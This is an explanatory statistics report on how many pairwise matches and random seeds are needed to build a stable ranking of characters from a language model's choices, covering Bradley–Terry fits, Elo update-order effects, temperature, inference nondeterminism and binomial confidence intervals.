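# How many matches per pair, and how many random seeds, an LLM preference ranking of characters needs

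## How a language model's choices become a ranking of characters

A large language model produces text by drawing one fragment after another from probabilities that it computes. To learn what a model favours, researchers often show it two options, record which one it picks, and repeat this with many pairs until they can sort all the options into one list. The options may be policies, jokes or possible states of the world, but in this report they are characters, which can be fictional figures, AI personas, or sets of traits in a short description. The finished list is a preference ranking, with the character the model picks most readily at the top.

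The psychologist L. L. Thurstone built a theory of judgement on paired comparisons in 1927, and chess organisations have long rated players from the results of their games. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a set of 500 short descriptions of states of the world, then fitted a scale of value to the answers. Because a model draws its answers at random, it can choose differently when given the same prompt again. A ranking of this kind is therefore an estimate from a sample, much like an opinion poll.

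### One match

A match is one query in which the model chooses between two characters. Suppose a researcher wants to know which characters a model would pick as colleagues. The prompt might read:

> Below are two characters. Which of them would you rather have as a colleague?
>
> K: Sherlock Holmes, a brilliant and solitary detective.
>
> T: Captain Ahab, a whaling captain bent on revenge.
>
> Reply with the letter only.

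The model returns "K". A short script looks up the letter, finds that it stood for Holmes, and adds one to his wins over Ahab. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the script reads only the final choice.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, label the two items in each pair with letters drawn at random, so that a bias towards one letter does not consistently favour one item. They also show each pair in both orders and use four wordings of the question, some of which tell the model to answer in a role, such as that of a professional comedian.

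Some replies name neither letter because the model refuses to choose or writes about the merits of both characters. Chawla and colleagues discard such replies, so the number of usable matches varies a little from pair to pair. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) records a tied vote between two models as half a win for each, and a researcher can treat a refusal in the same way. Suppose ten queries about Holmes and Ahab produce six choices of Holmes, two of Ahab and two refusals. If the researcher discards the refusals, Holmes wins 6 of 8 matches, or 75%. Under the half-win rule, he wins 7 of 10, or 70%. Half wins pull a pair towards an even split, while discarding refusals leaves fewer usable matches for pairs that often produce them, perhaps pairs of murderers. Neither rule is clearly right, but researchers need to choose one before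 the first query and report how many replies it affected.

The meaning of a high rank also depends on the question the model is asked. Chawla and colleagues used four sets of items, one of which came from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. Its items were kinds of people, such as executives, athletes and pregnant women. The model had to name the person to sacrifice, and the researchers recorded that person as the winner, so a high score in that ranking means the model tended to choose that kind of person to be sacrificed.

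### Twenty characters

This report uses one invented study as its example throughout. The study has 20 characters, including Holmes and Ahab. Each can be paired with 19 others, and each pair contains two characters, so there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. A design that matches every pair is called a round robin.

The number of matches per pair, m, includes all comparisons of the same two characters, across every wording and both presentation orders. The study takes 190 × m matches, and each character plays 19 × m of them. At m = 10, that is 1,900 queries, with 190 matches per character.

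### Three ways to score

The simplest score is a character's win rate, the share of its matches that it wins. Chawla and colleagues use a variant, the Borda count, which is the average of a character's win rates against each opponent. The two scores are equal when every pair has the same number of usable matches.

A win rate doesn't adjust for the strength of a character's opponents. This matters little in a full round robin, because every character faces all the others. If a study samples only some of the pairs, a character may have a high win rate because it faced weak opponents.

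The Bradley–Terry model corrects for that. Ernst Zermelo first published it in 1929, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each character i a strength s_i and assumes that the win probability depends only on the gap between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

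Two characters with equal strengths each have a 50% chance of winning. The gap between two strengths is the natural logarithm of the odds that the stronger character wins, so it is measured in log-odds. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.72 to 1, or a 73% chance of winning. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, and many programs make the strengths sum to zero.

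A program finds the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means it searches for the values that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. With these values, each character's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. So in a full round robin with equal m, the Bradley–Terry order is the same as the win-rate order, and the two scores differ only in how far apart they place the characters. The fit fails for a character that wins every match, because no finite strength is high enough. The usual remedy is a prior that pulls all strengths slightly towards the average.

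*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared scoring methods on two collections of human votes between chatbots. In the first, 11 chatbots each had between 501 and 529 matches, and the rank correlation between win rate and Bradley–Terry strength was 0.98 (1 means identical orders). In the second, matches per chatbot ranged from 954 to 30,416, and the correlation was 0.91. This is a reason to give each of the 20 characters about the same number of matches, because the ranking then depends less on the scoring method.

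Several studies of model preferences fit a close relative of Bradley–Terry that goes back to Thurstone and uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Chawla and colleagues keep the logistic curve but allow for a model that sometimes picks at random, because some models' responses to hard moral choices include statements that the pick is random. With probability α, the model chooses either character with equal probability, and otherwise it follows Bradley–Terry. At α = 0.2, a character with an 88% chance of winning under Bradley–Terry wins only about 80% of the time.

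The Elo rating comes from chess. Its formula for the win probability has the same shape, with a different unit:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

Since 10 equals exp(ln 10), the two formulas agree when the Elo difference is 400/ln 10 times the gap in strength, or about 174 Elo points per unit of log-odds.

| Gap in strength (log-odds) | Win probability of the stronger character | Elo points |
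|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 17 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 43 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 |

Elo differences sound larger than they are. A 17-point lead, for example, means the leader wins 21 matches in 40.

"Elo" is also the name of a procedure for updating ratings match by match. After each match, a character's rating changes by k × (result − predicted win probability), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the researcher chooses k. Suppose Holmes and Ahab both have 1,000 points and k is 32. If Holmes wins, he moves to 1,016 and Ahab to 984. These ratings depend on the order in which the program processes the matches, so *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* also reports a Bradley–Terry fit. Bradley–Terry strengths on the chess scale don't depend on match order, although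 both appear as "Elo" in many tables.

### Three characters by hand

Adding Elizabeth Bennet, the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, makes three pairs, with 20 matches each. The counts are invented. Each row gives a character's wins over the character in the column.

| | Bennet | Holmes | Ahab | Wins out of 40 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennet | – | 15 | 18 | 33 | 82.5% |
| Holmes | 5 | – | 15 | 20 | 50% |
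| Ahab | 2 | 5 | – | 7 | 17.5% |

Bennet beats Holmes 15 times to 5, or at odds of 3 to 1, so the gap between their strengths is ln 3, about 1.10. Holmes beats Ahab at the same odds, so that gap is also 1.10. Under the model, the gap between Bennet and Ahab is therefore 2.20, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or 18 wins in 20, and the table shows 18. If Holmes's strength is set to zero, Bennet's is 1.10 and Ahab's is −1.10. On the Elo scale, with Holmes at 1,000, Bennet has 1,191 points and Ahab has 809.

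Real counts rarely fit this neatly. If Bennet beats Ahab only 15 times instead of 18, their direct matches imply a gap of 1.10, while their results against Holmes still imply 2.20, so the fitted gap falls between the two. The fitted strengths are 0.76 for Bennet, 0 for Holmes and −0.76 for Ahab, which predict 13.6 wins for Bennet over Holmes and 16.4 over Ahab. Neither prediction matches the actual count of 15, but they add up to the 30 matches she won. The ranking stays the same, but changing three answers out of 60 cuts Bennet's lead over Holmes by about 60 Elo points.

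If Ahab instead beats Bennet 15 to 5 and the other two results stay the same, the preferences form a cycle, which no ranked list can represent. Each character wins 20 of 40 matches, so the model gives all three equal strength and predicts an even split in every pair, although each pair actually splits 75 to 25.

A language model's choices can form a cycle. In the Moral Machine data, Chawla and colleagues found that the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. They tested seven models on four sets of items, and in nearly every case noise around a single ranking could not explain such patterns. The patterns persisted when they held wording and presentation order fixed.

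This result is probably less serious for rankings than it sounds. The test measures how far a win probability falls short of what a single order requires. In the Moral Machine data, the average shortfall exceeded what noise would produce by roughly 3 to 9 percentage points for the typical wording and presentation order. A list can get such probabilities wrong and still name the winner of most pairs. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports that, for other models and items, a single fitted scale predicted 94% of held-out choices. Mazeika and colleagues found outright circles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. A single list of 20 characters is therefore often a usable summary, but a researcher should check the win table for circles before trusting it.

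### What one can ask of a ranking

Suppose the study of 20 characters ranks Bennet first. A sceptic might ask whether a rerun with the same prompts, differing only in the random choices, would give the same order. They might also ask whether the order would hold under another reasonable wording, such as "work alongside" instead of "have as a colleague". More fundamentally, they might ask whether the model has a preference at all.

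More matches can show whether a rerun would produce the same ranking, but they can show whether the ranking depends on the prompt's wording only if the researcher spreads them over several wordings. No number of matches can establish that the model's choices reflect a preference.

Zhou and Ackerman found that choices that fit a scale very well had no visible effect on the quality of a model's writing. After fitting the scales, they gave seven models writing tasks in the form of a competition and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. The outcome ranked either high or low on the model's own scale. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the entry with the high-ranking outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8%. The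 experiment tested only one kind of incentive, and a preference might affect behavior elsewhere.

There is also some doubt about whose preference a ranking would record. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits separate scales to one model under six persona prompts, including an evil persona and a slacker, and under no persona prompt. The highest-ranked tasks differ from persona to persona. The personas in that study make the choices, but they may also be among the options in a ranking of characters, so a researcher who uses personas in both roles has to keep the roles separate.

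From here on, "preference" means a pattern of choices under stated conditions. Chawla and colleagues use the word the same way, to mean that the model behaves as if it had an order in mind, and make no claim about the mechanism. The remaining questions, about reruns and wordings, have numerical answers.

Five sources of variation can change the ranking. The model samples its answers, so a character with a 60% win probability can easily lose six matches out of ten. If the study does not play a full round robin, the choice of pairs determines which opponents each character meets. If Elo ratings are updated after each match, the order in which matches are processed also affects the result. Presentation order matters most in close contests, where Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to choose the option labelled "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the option labelled "B". Wording can shift the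 win probabilities too, although they found that the scales of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when the question was rephrased. A new random seed, the number that starts a run's random generator, redraws the answers, as well as the pairs and the processing order if the study leaves those to chance. A new wording or presentation order can change the win probability itself, which rerunning the same prompts would not reveal.

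## What changes when only the random seed changes

A random number generator started with the same seed returns the same sequence every time, so a program that shuffles a list or draws a letter at random can repeat its choices. In the study of 20 characters, a seed can fix five kinds of random choice. Running more matches per pair reduces the effect of three of them.

| Random choice | What a new seed changes | Do more matches per pair reduce the effect? |
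|---|---|---|
| Sampling of answers | Who wins each match | Yes, in proportion to 1/√m |
| Draw of pairs | Which opponents each character meets, and how often | Yes, and a full round robin removes it |
| Shuffling of presentation order | How often each character comes first | Yes, and an equal split removes it |
| Sequence of Elo updates | The ratings that the same matches produce | No, if k stays the same |
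| Bootstrap resampling | The error bars | No, but more resamples do |

### Sampling the answer

The sampler is the part of the program that picks each fragment of text at random according to a set of probabilities, and temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens those probabilities. When the reply is one of two letters, this amounts to dividing the log-odds between them by the temperature. A model that picks Holmes over Ahab 60% of the time at temperature 1 picks him 69% of the time at 0.5, 88% at 0.2, and always at 0.

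Reruns agree more often at a low temperature, partly because lowering the temperature changes the win probability itself. At temperature 0, a model that would otherwise pick a character 51% of the time picks it every time, as does one that would pick it 99% of the time, and ten repeats of one prompt add almost nothing to the first. Measuring how strongly a model leans therefore requires a temperature above 0. Researchers should report the temperature they used, because halving it doubles every gap in log-odds between characters.

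At a fixed temperature above 0, more matches reduce the sampling error. For two equally strong characters, the standard error of a win share (its typical distance from the true value) is about 16 percentage points with 10 matches and 5 points with 100.

When a model can give only two one-token replies, an evaluator can skip the sampling and use the two probabilities directly, as Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. (A token is one of the fragments from which a model builds text.) For the Holmes and Ahab prompt, a single query gives the probabilities of "K" and "T", and therefore the win probability for that prompt. This fails if the model reasons in writing first, because the final letter then depends on which reasoning the sampler drew. It also requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider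 gives.

### Pairs, presentation order and error bars

If the researcher draws a random pair for each of 1,900 matches instead of playing a round robin, the average pair still meets 10 times, but by calculation some pairs meet only 4 times and others 16. A fixed schedule avoids this variation without adding matches. Choosing pairs based on earlier results may not improve accuracy much further. Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, had a language model rank the columns of a data table by how interesting a prediction from each would be. He scored the columns using 8 to 256 comparisons and measured the error against scores from 4,096. A method that used earlier results to choose each pair was almost exactly as accurate as simple counting, and it was harder to run in parallel.

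Shuffling the presentation order leaves a similar imbalance. If a coin flip decides which character comes first in each of ten matches, the split is exactly 5–5 only about 25% of the time, and 7–3 or more uneven 34% of the time. Suppose two characters are equally strong and the model chooses the first-shown character 60% of the time. A character shown first in seven of the ten matches then has an expected win rate of 54%, even though the model has no preference for it. Showing each pair equally often in both orders cancels this advantage.

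The bootstrap puts error bars on a ranking. A program draws matches at random from the recorded ones, putting each back after drawing it, until it has a new set of the original size. It then refits the strengths and repeats the process many times, using the spread of the fitted strengths to estimate their uncertainty. Changing the seed for this procedure changes only the error bars, not the ranking. With 100 resamples, the lower end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three lowest values, so it varies noticeably from seed to seed. With 1,000 or more, it depends on about 25 or more values, so it varies less, and the extra resamples add only computing time.

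### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

Hosted models often give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's calculations contain many such sums. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the program splits each sum among the processor's cores. When the number of other users changes, the rounding changes too, which very slightly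 alters the model's output probabilities.

The calculations that produce a reply rarely depend on which processor core finishes first, according to Thinking Machines. It therefore argues that the unpredictable timing of parallel processors, a common explanation for varying replies, is not the main cause. In its example, a matrix multiplication on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row. Computing one row alone gave different numbers from computing it as part of a full batch.

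Fixing the order of the sums removes the problem, with some loss of speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of such a fix in SGLang, a program for running open models. In 50 trials per test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, and three or four even when a single prompt was tested on its own. The deterministic mode produced only one output in every test. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs in vLLM, another such program, produced 80 different completions before the fix and one after it.

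At temperature 0, rounding differences probably have little effect on one-letter replies, because they can change the letter only if the two letters are almost equally probable. A long chain of reasoning has many more tokens that could change, and once one does, the rest of the text can change too. In the 1,000-run test, the completions agreed for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, according to Suiche in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. Results at temperature 0 should therefore vary more when the model reasons before choosing than when it replies with only the letter.

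Fixing the seed at a higher temperature does not guarantee identical results either, because the sampler applies the same random numbers to probabilities that can differ slightly between runs. Different hardware or software can also change the results. Saving every raw reply is the dependable way to make a published ranking reproducible, because others can then recompute it without querying the model again.

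### A fixed seed repeats the same luck

Even when a seed reproduces a run exactly, it doesn't make the ranking more accurate. If Holmes has a 60% chance of beating Ahab, about one seed in six gives him four wins or fewer in ten matches. A researcher who uses such a seed will see Ahab ahead every time they repeat the run, and may mistake that agreement for evidence that Ahab ranks higher.

Some interfaces accept a seed with each query. Ten copies of the same prompt with the same seed will return mostly the same reply, so the ten logged matches hold little more information than one. It is better to use one master seed to generate a different seed for every match.

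### The sequence of Elo updates

Elo ratings depend on the order in which matches are processed, so they can change even when the model's answers stay the same. Suppose Holmes beats Ahab in six matches out of ten, both start at 1,000 points, and k is 32. If the program processes Holmes's six wins first, he rises to 1,077 and Ahab falls to 923. Ahab's four wins then each earn him more points than any of Holmes's did, because he is beating a much higher-rated opponent, and Ahab finishes ahead. If Ahab's wins are processed first, Holmes finishes well ahead.

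| Method and sequence | Holmes | Ahab | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, Holmes's six wins first | 997 | 1,003 | Ahab by 6 |
| Elo, Ahab's four wins first | 1,045 | 955 | Holmes by 90 |
| Bradley–Terry, any sequence | 1,035 | 965 | Holmes by 70 |

Random shuffles are rarely this extreme, but playing more matches does not solve the problem. At k = 32, each new match between two closely rated characters removes about 9% of the rating gap from earlier matches, so older results gradually lose their influence. By a rough calculation, the final gap between two equal characters has a standard deviation of about 76 points, whether they have played 100 matches or 10,000. By comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit to 1,000 matches estimates the same gap with a standard error of about 11 points. In the study of 20 characters, each Elo rating would depend mostly on a character's last 40 or so matches, or about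 two against each opponent. Raising m from 10 to 100 would require ten times as many matches but barely make the Elo order more stable.

In *Elo Uncovered*, an early demonstration of the problem, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two language models, A and B, with A's win probability set at 0.51, 0.55 or 0.6. They then reshuffled the same results up to 10,000 times and recomputed the ratings each time, starting both models at 1,400 points. With a single sequence and a win probability near 0.5, the two ratings kept crossing. Ratings averaged over at least 100 shuffles were stable and ranked the models correctly, even when A's win probability was 0.55.

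Boubdir and colleagues describe the ratings as highly stable at win probabilities of 0.6 and above, but this must depend on k. A 60% win probability corresponds to a lead of 70 Elo points, which is less than the 76-point standard deviation at k = 32, so about one sequence in six would still end with the weaker model ahead. In their own tests of k from 1 to 64, single sequences became less reliable as k rose. With human votes, ratings were volatile for two chatbots that split their matches 51 to 49 and steady for pairs with a clear winner.

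A very small k can also produce the wrong order when characters face different opponents. In another simulation, A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. With k = 1 and ratings averaged over 100 shuffles, B wrongly finished ahead of A, by 1,454 points to 1,434. B had gained points from C, and the updates were too small to transfer enough of them to A. With k = 16, A finished ahead, by 1,460 to 1,453. A full round robin avoids this error because every character meets the same opponents, and a tiny k then ranks them in order of their win counts.

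Daynauth and colleagues, who compared rating methods in a 2025 computational linguistics conference paper, doubt that shuffling is enough. On their smaller collection of human votes, with 11 chatbots and 2,858 matches, they averaged Elo ratings over 10,000 shuffles, then repeated this with another 10,000, and two chatbots changed places. The two were probably almost tied, since by the rough calculation above, an average over 10,000 shuffles leaves a random error of less than one point in the gap between two ratings. The result is still a good reason to avoid Elo updating, because a Bradley–Terry fit needs no shuffles.

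The fit chooses the strengths that maximise this product over all pairs:

L = ∏ P(i beats j)^(wins of i over j) × P(j beats i)^(wins of j over i)

Only the win counts appear in it. Shuffling the matches doesn't change the counts, so it can't change the strengths.

But Elo outperformed Bradley–Terry when Daynauth and colleagues fitted each method to three quarters of 244,978 votes on 57 chatbots and used it to predict the rest. Elo had the best F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy from 0 to 1, at 0.90, against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. They attribute the difference to the uneven numbers of matches and to chatbots with lopsided records, whose strength Bradley–Terry overestimated. On the smaller, evenly matched collection, all the methods scored 0.87 or 0.88.

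They also looked at trios in which one chatbot beat a second and the second beat a third. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept the three in order in 77% of cases in the large collection and 57% in the small one, compared with 68% and 52.5% for Elo. They recommend Bradley–Terry for small, controlled comparisons, and a round robin of 20 characters is one. For large, uneven collections they prefer Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

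### What reruns of whole rankings have found

Few studies repeat an entire ranking to see how much it changes. Sato did so 20 times with GPT-5 nano, on one table with five columns and another with seven. He compared rankings built from pairwise choices with rankings the model wrote directly as a list. The figures below are the average Kendall rank correlation between runs, where 1 means identical orders.

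| Items ranked | Pairwise choices | Direct list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 columns | 0.854 | 0.615 |
| 7 columns | 0.766 | 0.689 |

Pairwise ranking was more stable on both tables, though only modestly on the second. Agreement among the direct lists also varied much more, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.34, compared with 0.13 and 0.14 for pairwise ranking.

If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.854 among five items means two runs disagreed on an average of about 0.7 of the ten pairs. For seven items, 0.766 means they disagreed on about 2.5 of the 21 pairs. At the same rates, two rankings of 20 characters would disagree on about 14 to 22 of their 190 pairs. This is a rough estimate, because the number of disagreements depends on how close the items are and how many matches each ranking uses.

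Published evaluations more often control one random choice and leave others free. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) compared methods for adapting a chatbot to individual users. They generated the final responses at temperature 0, had GPT-4o mini judge them in pairs, and derived an Elo ranking as one of several measures. Temperature 0 largely fixes the text the judge reads, but it doesn't affect the order of the Elo updates. They also averaged their main scores over three data splits, which is a broader check than a rerun because it changes the training examples and test questions as well as the random choices.

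### Sharing a seed between models

Corvelo Benz and colleagues use seeds to compare models more efficiently. In their method, coupled generation, every model samples its tokens with the same random numbers. Suppose two models answer a question correctly with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. With separate random numbers, the difference between their scores on one attempt has a variance of 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. With shared random numbers and two possible answers, the weaker model is never right when the stronger is wrong, so the variance falls to 0.09 while the average difference stays at 0.1. In tests on standard benchmarks, coupling reached the same precision with up to 75% fewer samples, and the reduction was largest for very similar models.

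In pairwise contests between models' answers, coupling the models by giving them the same random numbers can change the ranking itself, even with unlimited samples. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with three models and two questions. With separate random numbers, the third model has the highest average win rate, at 0.162, and the first has the lowest, at 0.155. With shared random numbers, the first leads with 0.053 and the third has 0.030. They found a smaller change in an experiment with 500 questions, 10 seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first with separate random numbers, but the original ranked first alone with shared ones.

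Much of this comes from how ties are counted. Coupled models give equally good answers more often, and a win rate that gives no credit for ties falls as ties become more common. In the three-model example, counting each tie as half a win gives the same order under both methods, with the first model on top. The reversal is therefore more a reason to choose the rule for ties in advance than a hidden effect of randomness.

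In a study of characters, one model makes each choice, so there is nothing to couple within a match. Coupling helps when comparing how two models rank the 20 characters. If both models receive the same prompts with the same seeds, some of the random variation cancels out of the comparison. This requires control over the sampler and, in the method's present form, models that share a token vocabulary.

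### A seed test

A seed test repeats the whole study several times to find out whether the ranking varies only as much as expected from the sampling of answers. The researcher keeps the model version, characters, prompts, temperature, m, treatment of refusals and scoring method the same, but gives each rerun a new master seed, which produces new seeds for all the matches. The reruns are best interleaved in time, because a provider might change the model from one day to the next.

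For each character, the researcher computes the standard deviation of its win rate across the reruns. The sampling of answers alone predicts a value of

√(average of p(1 − p) / 190)

for m = 10, where 190 is the number of matches a character plays in one run and p is its win probability for each prompt, estimated from all the reruns together. If every match were even, this would be 3.6 percentage points. If the average of p(1 − p) were 0.20, it would be 3.2 points.

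The two presentation orders need separate values of p. Suppose a character plays equally many matches in each order and wins 90% when it comes first and 10% when it comes second. Using its overall share of 50% as p gives a p(1 − p) of 0.25, but the correct value is 0.09, because p(1 − p) is 0.09 in each order.

A standard deviation from five reruns is too uncertain to judge a single character by, so the comparison should combine all 20 characters. The researcher divides the average observed variance by the average predicted variance and takes the square root. If sampling is the only source of variation and the characters are close in strength, this ratio should fall in the following ranges 95% of the time.

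| Reruns | Queries at m = 10 | Expected range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,700 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| 5 | 9,500 | 0.84 to 1.16 |
| 10 | 19,000 | 0.89 to 1.11 |

Five reruns are a reasonable choice for most studies. The researcher can also pool the five runs into one ranking with 50 matches per pair.

A ratio above the range points to another source of variation, such as uneven presentation orders, randomly drawn pairs or a change in the model during the study. If the scores are Elo ratings, the researcher can test the effect of update order separately by reshuffling one saved set of matches, which takes no new queries. A ratio below the range usually means the answers are not independent draws, perhaps because the program reused a seed or the provider returned stored replies. In that case, there are fewer independent matches than the log records, and the error bars are too narrow.

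## How many matches settle a single pair

Take Holmes and Ahab on their own. Suppose the model picks Holmes with probability p in every match, and that no match influences another. His share of the wins in m matches then has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / m)

In a full ranking, both characters' results against the other 18 also help to place them, but here only the matches between the two count.

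### The chance of a wrong majority

With an odd number of matches, the majority points the wrong way whenever Holmes wins fewer than half. In three matches at p = 0.6, Ahab wins all three with probability 0.4³ = 0.064 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288, so the majority is wrong 35% of the time. The same sum for longer series gives these chances of a wrong majority:

| Matches | p = 0.55 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 |
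|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 32% | 16% | 6% |
| 11 | 37% | 25% | 8% | 1% |
| 25 | 31% | 15% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 51 | 24% | 7% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An even number of matches can end in a tie, which happens 20% of the time with ten matches at p = 0.6. If a coin flip breaks ties, the right leader is picked exactly as often with ten matches as with nine. The tenth match is still worth playing because an even number lets each character appear first equally often.

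To find how many matches make the majority right 95% of the time, treat Holmes's share of wins as a bell curve centred on p. It falls below one half 5% of the time when one half lies 1.645 standard errors below p:

p − 1/2 = 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / m)

Solving for m gives

m = 2.71 × p(1 − p) / (p − 1/2)²

That is about 268 matches at p = 0.55, 65 at 0.6 and 15 at 0.7. At p = 0.51 it is about 6,760.

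The number of matches needed grows quickly as Holmes's lead over an even split shrinks, because the standard error falls only with the square root of m. If the lead is half as large, the standard error must also be halved, which takes four times as many matches. The factor p(1 − p) has little effect when p is near one half, because it stays close to 0.25.

This calculation assumes a known p, but a researcher sees only the wins and wants a lead too large to put down to luck. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for that stricter goal, n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of p from one half. With that many matches, the researcher has a 90% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level. The constant is (1.96 + 1.28)²/4, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors the lead must exceed to rule out an even split, and the extra 1.28 raises the chance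 that it does to 90%. Lee wrote the rule for human judges, but the arithmetic holds for any independent choices between two options.

| Win probability | Matches for a 95% chance of a correct majority | Matches for a 90% chance of a significant lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 268 | 1,052 |
| 0.6 | 65 | 263 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 66 |

In the study of 20 characters, 65 matches for each of the 190 pairs would take 12,350 queries, and 263 would take almost 50,000.

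More matches bring the majority closer to the model's own leaning under that prompt, even if other judges or people lean the other way. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared AI judges with human voters on 23 pairs of AI systems. For each judge and pair, it found the smallest number of verdicts that favored the same system as the human voters in at least 95% of resamples. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts on each of 22 pairs, while the human votes needed 50 or more on eight. Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach 95% on eight pairs at any number tested, and GPT-6 Luna fell short on 16.

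### What a 5–0 result shows

Suppose Holmes wins all five of his matches against Ahab. His observed share is 100%, so the usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 5) = 0, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty left. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by working directly from the binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the win probability at which five straight wins would happen only 2.5% of the time. That is 0.025^(1/5), or 0.478, so the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 100%.

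A 5–0 result is therefore good evidence against a strong preference for Ahab, but it doesn't quite rule out an even split. Two evenly matched characters produce a 5–0 score, in either direction, once in 16 series. If all 190 pairs were even, about 12 would end 5–0. The score also doesn't establish how strong the preference is, since it occurs 17% of the time at p = 0.7 and 59% at p = 0.9.

The Wilson interval, another common choice for small samples, runs from 57% to 100% and so excludes an even split. It contains the true value about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some win probabilities, whereas Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95%. When only one of the two intervals excludes an even split, it is sensible to play more matches. Both exclude it after six straight wins.

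| Result | Share of wins | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 47.8% to 100% |
| 6–4 | 60% | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| 10–0 | 100% | 69.2% to 100% |
| 15–5 | 75% | 50.9% to 91.3% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 49.7% to 69.7% |

### Near-ties and pairs that need more matches

A 5–5 score and a 500–500 score both put Holmes's share at 50%. After ten matches, the interval runs from 19% to 81%, so the model might strongly favour either character. After a thousand, it runs from 47% to 53%, so any preference is slight.

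A researcher must decide how small a lead is too small to matter before calling a pair a near-tie. If win probabilities between 45% and 55% count as near-ties, the whole interval must lie inside that band, which takes about 400 matches even when the wins split exactly evenly. If the interval contains 50% but extends beyond the band, the pair is unresolved. Lee makes the same point about human evaluations, where an inconclusive result often means there were too few judgements, not that the two models are equally good.

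Close pairs are common enough to matter. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive human votes, Lee found that 17.6% had win shares between 40% and 60%. On a platform for comparing computer code, the figure was 41%. Characters may not follow the same pattern, but a ranking of 20 has 19 adjacent pairs, and adjacent pairs tend to be close.

Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate δ before setting the full number. In one worked example, a share of 56% in a pilot of 50 implies 731 judgements. That figure is very rough, because the pilot's standard error is 7 percentage points. If the true win probability were 63%, only about 160 judgements would be needed. If it were 49%, the other option would lead by a margin too small for any ordinary study to detect. A pilot can therefore separate lopsided pairs from close ones, but it is too small to measure the margin in a close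 pair.

### How often real verdicts flip

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides some realistic values of p for the binomial table. Two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of chatbot answers 50 times each at temperature 1. Yagubyan chose pairs whose answers were similar in quality. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one, averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

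The median flip rates were only 4% and 6%, so most of the flips came from a minority of pairs. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight pairs and GPT-4.1-mini on ten, but each had eight pairs with flip rates above 20%. The order of the two answers varied at random, so some of these flips reflect a preference for one position as well as sampling.

Yagubyan then drew smaller sets of verdicts and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50.

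| Pairs | Verdicts for 90% agreement | Verdicts for 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with flip rates below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with flip rates of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

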